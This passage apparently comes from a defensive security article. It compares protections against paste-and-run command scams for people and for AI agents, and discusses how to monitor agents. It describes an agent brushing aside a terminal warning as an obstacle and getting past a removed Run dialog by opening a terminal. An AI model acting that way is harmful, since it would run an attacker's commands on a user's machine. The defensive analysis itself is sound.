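| A terminal warning about pasted text | The person's hesitation | Unreliable, since an agent may dismiss it as another obstacle |
| Removing the Run dialog | The missing program | Partly, since an agent can open a terminal instead |
| Allowing only scripts from trusted publishers | The operating system | Yes, for the scripts that the rule covers |
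| Blocking malicious domains | The network | Yes, once someone has identified the domain |

The defences that carry over best to AI agents don't depend on anyone noticing a scam. Even these need to cover more than one attack route, since removing the Run dialog won't protect people from TerminalFix.

Monitoring designed for attacks on people is harder to apply to agents. An agent that uses a terminal leaves nothing in the history of the Run dialog. A built-in tool that contacts an unfamiliar server is suspicious on an accountant's computer, but a programming agent may use built-in tools this way many times a day. A company could run its agents under separate accounts so that investigators can tell an agent's commands from an employee's and check them against the agent's assigned task.
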